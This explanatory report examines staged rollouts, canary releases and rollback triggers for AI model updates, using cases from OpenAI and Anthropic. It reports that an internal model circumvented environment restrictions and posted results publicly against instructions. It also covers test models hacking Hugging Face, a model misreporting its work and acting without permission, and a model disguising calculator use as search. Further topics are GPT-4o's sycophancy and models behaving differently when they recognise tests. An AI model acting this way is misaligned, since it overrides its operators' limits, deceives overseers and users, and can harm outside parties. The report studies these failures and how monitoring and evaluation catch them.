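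Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take a random sample of messages from recent conversations, after removing identifying details. They delete everything after each sampled message, including the old model's answer, and have the new model write its own. An automated audit searches the new answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model labels each answer for 20 known kinds. The share of answers with each label is the forecast. After release, the researchers make the same measurements on real traffic to check the forecast.

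A forecast like this could also help an operator run a canary. If the operator expects a fault in 15 of every 100,000 answers and the canary produces it in 60, live use differs from the replay in some important way, and it would be sensible to pause the rollout until somebody knows why.

Half of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. OpenAI also compared replay with its usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. For example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 cases per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Replay predicted a fall, but the new model did worse on the difficult prompts.

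For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of them hardly changed. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live service, which better engineering may reduce.

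Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises one. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it picked out nearly all the traditional ones, but it labelled just 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day on a service that handled a billion daily messages. A failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

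The study also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and business customers' traffic. People may well use temporary chats for subjects they don't want on record, so some kinds of harm could be more common there than in the sample.

#### When a conversation would have gone another way

Replay resembles shadow traffic, which copies live requests to a new version. Copying works well for price lookups, but in a conversation the user's next message depends on the last answer. Suppose a user wants to know which laptop to buy, the old model responds with a question about the budget, and the user replies "£600". If the new model would have responded with a recommendation instead, the user's reply would not follow from it.

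An operator who kept copying this user's messages to the new model would have to choose which earlier answers to include. If the operator included the old model's answers, the new model would be continuing a conversation it might never have had, but if the operator included the new model's own answers, the user's messages would soon stop making sense because the user was replying to the old model.

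Replay avoids the second problem by stopping after one answer. It shows reasonably well how the new model responds in realistic situations, but not where it would lead a user over 20 messages. If a new model agreed a little too readily with a user's suspicions, the user might become more suspicious and get still more agreement. A replay would not show most of this because each test begins with a history that the old model helped to write.

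OpenAI says that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. This is weak evidence about harm that builds up gradually, because the labels covered only the final answer in each conversation.

Replay is riskier with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. If a new agent replayed an old task with real tools, it could send an email twice or delete a file. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. It gives this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. On employees' coding tasks, a third model compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

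Outside researchers can't normally see a developer's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts would be useful for spotting large differences between models, but not small ones.

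### Employees and volunteers

A replay can only use tasks that people gave to earlier models. Employees can try tasks that those models couldn't do, and they can explain what went wrong. But an employee's agent may have access to the company's code and internal systems, so an employee stage isn't necessarily safer than a public one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release, in which some staff had monitored access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods without help. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round. In one case its instructions were to share results only inside the company, but it got past the restrictions on its environment and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not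 revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result isn't. The monitor can pause the work and ask the user to review it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

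This was a sensible response, but the replay is a fairly easy test. OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying those same failures, so the safeguards may do worse on new ones. The company also notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. Several weeks without a serious incident is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much people used the model. If staff ran 3,000 long tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 tasks.

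The stage also failed to keep the model's actions inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already used the method in their own work. Publishing a useful training method did little harm, but a model that can reach the internet can affect people outside the company even when only employees can use it.

A model can cause harm before employees use it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.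 If a model can attack other computers, the first stage of its rollout is the first time it runs with tools.

A developer can also add a stage for volunteers outside the company. In May 2025, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch. A volunteer can explain that a model has become oddly flattering, which is much more informative than a thumbs-down. But people who enjoy testing chatbots may be less likely to depend on one for advice or company, so their experience, like that of Tesla's early drivers, may not apply to the people a fault would hurt most.

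### GPT-6 Astra and stages chosen for risk

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in stages that depended partly on what the model could do. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold and had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards.

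OpenAI began the rollout of its Astra models internally. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company introduced evaluations that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before letting more employees use the models as coding agents. A monitoring system alerted staff who could stop the work. The system card and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) both report that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

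On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, which 9to5Mac identifies as members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak. 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reports that Business and Pro customers began to get access a day later, and Plus customers a few hours after that. Plus customers could use Astra in ChatGPT's Work and Codex tools but not in the ordinary chat window, according to Notebookcheck. In large organisations, Astra stayed off until an administrator enabled it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

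OpenAI also released the model's abilities in stages. The public version reviewed code for security flaws but refused more advanced work, such as writing a program to demonstrate an attack. A small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first, followed by approved defenders.

A random percentage rollout would have been a poor substitute for these limits. A small random group limits the harm when bad answers hurt only the people who read them, but a single attacker can use the model to harm people who have never used it. If a service had 100 million users, a random 1% would be a million people, and a few of them might well be attackers. When one user can do that much damage, it makes more sense to select the users who get the ability than to limit their number.

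However, these stages left little time to find problems in ordinary use. Security organisations use a model differently from most ChatGPT customers, and a day is too short for slow harm to appear. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the initial limit was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities, and compares it with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Giving defenders a head start is a good reason to stage a release, but it doesn't test the model.

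OpenAI's later releases also often reached its higher-paying customers first, whereas Cloudflare updates free users before most paying ones. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to the ordinary chat window on 7 October, paid users received it a day before free users. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that most paid users got a model called Sol while free users got one called Luna, so OpenAI could learn little about Luna's answers from Sol's that day.

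Stages also depend on what the developer does when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI releases systems and learns from their use, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argued that a company post on the subject inclined the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). With Astra's hacking ability, however, OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure of the danger. This is harder to do with everyday behaviour, because nobody can rule out every way a chatbot might give bad advice.

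### Why model updates are rarely small

Release engineers try to keep deployments small, so that they have few changes to suspect if something breaks. With ordinary software, they can often put each change behind its own feature flag. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to its training process separately, but then combines them in one updated model. That model has a single set of weights, so engineers can't switch off one adjustment on its own.

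The adjustments can also affect one another. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Adding a new signal reduces the influence of the others, so an adjustment that looks good alone may cause problems when combined with others. OpenAI suspects this happened in April 2025.

With ten adjustments, a developer would need to train 45 extra models to test every pair, and those tests could still miss a fault that requires three adjustments together. After finding a fault, the developer could instead train ten models that each leave out a different adjustment and see which of them behave properly. This is a practical way to look for a cause, but users would have to wait for a fix while those models are trained.

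Releasing each adjustment separately has drawbacks too. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If each had contained ten adjustments, releasing them separately would have meant about one release a week, each needing its own evaluations and A/B test. OpenAI would have had little time to look for harm that appears slowly before the next release, and users would have had to get used to a slightly different model every week.

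When a model update ships with product changes, a rollout tests them together. The October release of GPT-6 in ChatGPT came with a new interface that could show diagrams and working calculators. If people used ChatGPT more afterwards, a comparison with the old version wouldn't show whether they liked the answers or the interface. An operator could separate the two effects by giving a third group the new model with the old interface.

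OpenAI concluded in 2025 that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The size of an engineering change is a poor predictor of how much a model's behaviour will change, so even a minor update needs the full set of behavioural checks.

### How dated versions let customers run their own canary

Many businesses build products on a developer's model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. A dated version has a release date in its name, and the developer promises not to change the model while that version remains available. The developer may switch an undated name to a newer model from one day to the next.

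A business that has access to two dated versions of a model can run a canary without the developer's help. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 10,000 claims a day, and the old version gets 2% of them wrong. The insurer could send a random 5% of claims to the new version, keep another 5% on the old one as a control and have staff check both. It would need about 1,140 claims in each group, or a little over two days of claims, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 4%. Its engineers could roll back just by changing the version name in their software.

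The insurer has an advantage over the developer because it has one task and its staff can usually agree on the right answer. A new model may be better on average but worse at sorting insurance claims, and the developer's own A/B test probably wouldn't reveal that.

Undated names offer much less protection. *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (tech234a, 2026) quotes release notes in which OpenAI said it was changing GPT-5.5 Instant's style in both ChatGPT and the API. The model kept its name. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT without renaming it, and the changes included letting several agents work on a task at once. The same name can also refer to different models at the same time. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its API differed slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat window, so a business using the API can't assume what ChatGPT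 users report will apply to its own product.

A developer can change the filters and monitors around a model without changing its dated version. OpenAI's monitoring system for Astra, for example, can stop a task in the API if it detects possible unauthorised behaviour. If OpenAI made the system more sensitive, some customers' tasks might start to fail on the same version.

When a developer withdraws a dated model version, customers lose the baseline for testing its replacement and the version they would roll back to. A business that hasn't finished its canary by the deadline has to move all its remaining traffic at once. Customers also can't rerun old requests on the withdrawn version to investigate a disputed decision. Developers can't run every old model forever, since each one occupies expensive computers, but they can announce withdrawals early enough for customers to complete a proper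 comparison.

Before the deadline, a business can save a few thousand typical requests with the old version's answers. It can then give the same requests to any later model and compare the results. But this only tests the new model on old requests. If errors rise a month after the switch, the business can't run that month's claims through the old version to find out whether the new model or harder claims caused the increase.

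## Faults that staged checks missed in GPT-4o and Claude

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people and encouraged bad decisions. The update had done well in an A/B test because the users in the test liked it. That summer, three bugs degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models for weeks before engineers traced them. Users complained early, but the first bug affected too few requests for Anthropic's checks to detect it.

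### An update that users preferred

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the GPT-4o update, each with a slightly different training recipe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company picked a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

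The company's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI, however, says that some testers worried about the tone and some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The difference matters because concerns are easier to overrule when they are vague. Either way, OpenAI had a warning and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

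The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI called the changes to the model's manner subtle. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

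OpenAI spent the weekend studying early use and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

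OpenAI did its two days of monitoring after the update had reached everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If the company had held the rollout at 5% over the weekend, about 25 million of them would have had the new version, and they would probably still have posted plenty of complaints.

### Why the A/B test favoured flattery

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users may also give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of users may also have contributed, because it sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

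The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answer, especially if that person is a user. This is plausible, because someone who asks whether their business plan is any good has a stake in the answer that a stranger rating it lacks. But the newsletter calls the question understudied.

The A/B test also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the model to give answers that earn approval, so the model was likely to score well whether or not its advice had improved. A larger test would not have helped, because users did prefer HH and more data would only have made OpenAI more confident of that.

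The rise in daily return was separate evidence, but ambiguous, because people come back to a tool that flatters them as well as to one that helps them. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. This would help if users get tired of flattery, but it would help less with users who come to depend on it, because their continued use would look like satisfaction.

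The public backlash is harder to explain, since this version did so well in the test. People may enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating after several answers. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority while most users still liked the model. In that case, the average rating would not have fallen however long OpenAI waited.

### A better trigger for sycophancy

A canary release works only if engineers can count failures. OpenAI was probably counting some failures as successes, because users could give a thumbs-up to an answer that wrongly called their plan brilliant. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety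 researcher, argues that the company should have had these tests, but also asks what they would have shown. Even with such tests, a score only stops a release if somebody has set a limit beforehand.

A better trigger would have used judgements made independently of the user. OpenAI could have taken a random sample of answers from both groups in the A/B test and had reviewers mark the sycophantic ones without knowing which version produced them. To detect a rise in sycophantic answers from 5% to 7.5%, it would have needed about 1,500 answers from each version, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two error rates. A service as large as ChatGPT produces that many almost immediately. Labelling them would take longer, but probably no longer than the rollback and investigation took.

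The rollback trigger would also have needed a fixed limit on sycophancy. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. A limit relative to the previous version can miss a gradual decline like this. If each update is allowed to be up to 10% more sycophantic than the one before, five updates can raise the rate of sycophancy by 61% without triggering a rollback.

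OpenAI's release process should also have specified what happens when testers are uneasy about a model. An objection from the team responsible for the model's behaviour could automatically pause a release until somebody has tested the specific concern. Giving every tester a veto would be excessive, because people often dislike a new tone simply because it is new. A pause in April 2025 would have delayed the update by a few days, and nothing in the update seems to have been urgent.

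### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI later built the missing sycophancy evaluation. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, which it had not done in the April test. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

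The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If training and evaluation used similar scoring methods, the model may partly have learned to score well, much as HH had learned to satisfy users. This makes outside tests useful. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to encourage delusional thinking or dependence.

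OpenAI has checked smaller updates too. When it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, but it gave no figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may have delusions or mania. OpenAI used them to compare the default model of 15 August 2025 with the version it launched on 3 October. By April 2026 it was also simulating long conversations in which an imaginary user responds to the model's latest message, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

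OpenAI's promise to let behaviour block a launch is harder to check, because companies rarely announce the releases they hold back. Less than six weeks after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, that it had deployed less than a week before. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. In this case, the content of the answers triggered the rollback. The same trigger would not necessarily catch flattery, which a filter for prohibited content is unlikely to flag.

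The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is stronger evidence. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch over these behavioural faults. But such faults also alarm businesses, and they came after a summer of serious incidents with OpenAI's agents. The case does not show what the company would do if users loved a model and only a few testers had doubts.

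Deciding what counts as a problem also takes judgement. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed typical conversations and found signs that the model invented facts more often than its predecessor. The company suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing false positives, and it released the model while promising to investigate. This may well have been right, but OpenAI still launched the model with a bad result unexplained.

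OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and to describe their known limitations. It has mostly announced them. For example, its release notes cover a March 2026 update that removed teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe" from the ends of answers. However, the short entries for such updates list improvements and no limitations. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking at two settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, called Extended, which people chose to get more thinking. The release notes cover the January change in an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting after 25 days.

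OpenAI still treats usage as an important measurement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is an ordinary business goal, but daily return was also one of the measurements on which HH had done better.

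### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equally good answers on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that serve the models to users.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, inputs of up to a million tokens (pieces of text). At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

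The second bug began on 25 August with a configuration mistake on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. On TPUs, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones because of a bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. The engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

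This last bug was extremely hard to reproduce because it depended on the model's configuration and on how many requests the chips were processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, found complaints about Opus 3 that matched it, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. On 9 September it announced that it had resolved two separate issues. Three days later it added to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second issue also affected Opus 3. The postmortem of 17 September listed three bugs.

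### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Anthropic's evaluations missed faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude produces one absurd token during a coding task, it may notice and still finish correctly, so the evaluation counts a success. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Averaging over all traffic made the first bug almost impossible to see. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude succeeds on 75% of correctly routed requests and 65% of misrouted ones. Combining the two groups would hide the 10-point difference.

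| Comparison | Success rates | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before the bug and with 0.8% misrouted | 75% and 74.92% | about 4.6 million |
| All traffic, before the bug and with 16% misrouted | 75% and 73.4% | about 11,700 |
| Correctly routed requests and misrouted ones | 75% and 65% | about 325 |

Some users also fared worse than the average suggested. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to get that user's next messages too. Sticky routing is good practice in a canary release, but here it concentrated the bad answers on particular users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Others saw nothing wrong, so users' reports conflicted.

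Anthropic already deployed changes to small canary groups first. Its postmortem omits the size of these groups and what engineers measured in them, but each change could plausibly have passed. A canary for the 5 August change would have handled more than 99% of its Sonnet 4 requests correctly if the error was as rare there as elsewhere. The 29 August change did what engineers wanted, and caused harm only because of a routing error that was already more than three weeks old. A canary limited to customers of Google's cloud service would have shown nothing, because misrouting affected fewer than four requests in a million there.

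Canary releases rely on comparisons to link a failure to the change that caused it. The comparisons failed to do this because the bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a server change that looked standard.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at conversations, particularly ones that users have not reported, so they couldn't read many of the bad answers they needed to find the bugs. Dropping these limits would be a bad tradeoff, because a company can detect faults like the first two without reading anyone's conversations.

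For the routing error, a program could have counted the short requests arriving at servers meant for very long ones, without anyone judging the quality of the answers. For the second bug, it could have counted answers containing a writing system that did not appear in the prompt, and reported only the totals for each type of chip. Some of these answers would be legitimate translations, but the control group would have them too. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

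These triggers look obvious only in hindsight, and nobody can write a counter for every possible bug. A more general check is to send the same test prompts repeatedly to every combination of model, hardware and server group, under real load, and compare the results by combination. Anthropic could also label each complaint with the server and software version that produced the answer. Engineers could then see, without reading the conversations, whether complaints cluster. Ten complaints from one small group of servers would be much more informative than ten from the whole service.

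### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, but in the software around the model. Its post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints to three changes, which reached different users at different times.

| Change | In force | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | People using the default setting with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
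| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | People using the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | People using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

The first change made medium effort the default in Claude Code, trading slightly worse results in Anthropic's tests for far less delay. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium.

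This did not necessarily mean that users approved, since many people never change a default and some unhappy users may not have known that the setting was the cause. Anthropic eventually decided it had made the wrong trade-off. A canary could have measured the shorter delays and the poorer work, but not how much quality users would give up for speed. A better trigger would have set a maximum acceptable loss of quality on long coding tasks and required a named person to approve any larger loss.

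The second change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the session, so the reasons for each edit are available on later turns. Engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less access to the reasons for what it was doing.

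The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displays its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

The canary method assumes that failures appear quickly, which was wrong in this case. A test that used only fresh sessions could run for a month without finding this bug. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of his own and estimated that he spends more time in them than in recently started ones. He is one unusually heavy user, but Anthropic could measure how common his habits are by counting the messages people send after an hour's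 break.

A technical trigger might have caught this fault. Each deletion also stopped the service from reusing stored work from earlier requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. If engineers had compared resumed sessions on the old and new versions, they would probably have seen less reuse on the new one, without having to judge whether Claude seemed forgetful.

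The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the line hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so its effect may not be 3% in every setting.

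A drop of this size is easy to miss. If the success rate on coding tasks falls from 60% to 57%, a comparison with 500 separate tasks for each prompt would detect the drop only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting it, engineers would need about 4,200 tasks per prompt. They would need fewer if they gave both prompts the same tasks.

Anthropic also released the line setting length limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, which made it hard for outsiders to separate the prompt's effect from the model's. Anthropic could have avoided this by putting the line behind its own feature flag and giving a random group of users the new model without it. It could then have compared the two groups' results and removed the line if the difference exceeded a preset threshold.

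InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Her audit cannot separate the effects of the three causes, but a developer could use a similar measurement in a canary. The number of files a coding agent reads before its first edit is easy to count, and a sudden fall would be a good reason to pause a rollout and look at the results.

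### Whether Anthropic's repairs worked

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. The 2026 episode is indirect evidence of progress. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it needed weeks to find the faults in them. Better monitoring could explain the difference, though the company does not say which check it relied on.

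The improvement did not extend to Claude Code. Anthropic again struggled to distinguish early complaints from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. It began investigating in early March and fixed the last of the three problems on 20 April, although one of them began only on 16 April.

Anthropic then made a second set of promises, saying that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the tool's system prompt. It had already built tools to make prompt changes easier to review. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases the user quoted differ from the length limits Anthropic published, so they may be separate instructions.

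The most relevant promise was to add soak periods (another name for bake time) and gradual rollouts for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". The lower reasoning effort and the length limits would clearly qualify. The caching change might not have, because it was meant to save time and money, and an engineer could reasonably have classified it that way. It would be safer to stage every change that alters what the model receives, whatever its purpose.

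## Measuring harm in what a model says during a rollout

One of Anthropic's server bugs put Thai characters into answers to English questions. Flattery, false reassurance and bad medical advice are harder to count. To roll back an update over these faults, an operator needs a signal that separates harmful answers from harmless ones before most users have the new version.

| Signal | What it measures | Main weakness |
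|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Whether people like an answer | People may like harmful answers |
| Complaints | Faults that users notice and report | They miss harm that users don't notice |
| Harm classifiers | Content in fixed categories, such as threats | They miss harm outside those categories |
| Judge models | Almost any fault that the operator can describe | Wrong flags can far outnumber rare harms |
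| Fixed test prompts | How often a model fails on chosen questions | They don't give the failure rate in ordinary use |
| Tests that compare output distributions | Whether the answers have changed at all | They can't tell a good change from a bad one |

A harm classifier is usually a small model trained to recognise a few kinds of content, so an operator can run it on every answer. A judge model is a language model that labels answers according to written instructions. It is more flexible but costs more to run, so operators tend to use it on a random sample.

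### Why user ratings can reward harm

User ratings are easy to collect and arrive quickly, but in April 2025 users gave favourable ratings to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Experiments have since found that people tend to prefer sycophantic answers even when those answers worsen their judgement.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

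The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants did not know that Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong in all four disputes. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

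After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

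The experiments measured what people said after one short interaction, not what they did later. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from annoyance at criticism. Either way, an operator who relies on ratings would mistakenly favour the sycophantic model. Judging by the spread of ratings in the live chat, an A/B test with about 150 people on each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in quality ratings.

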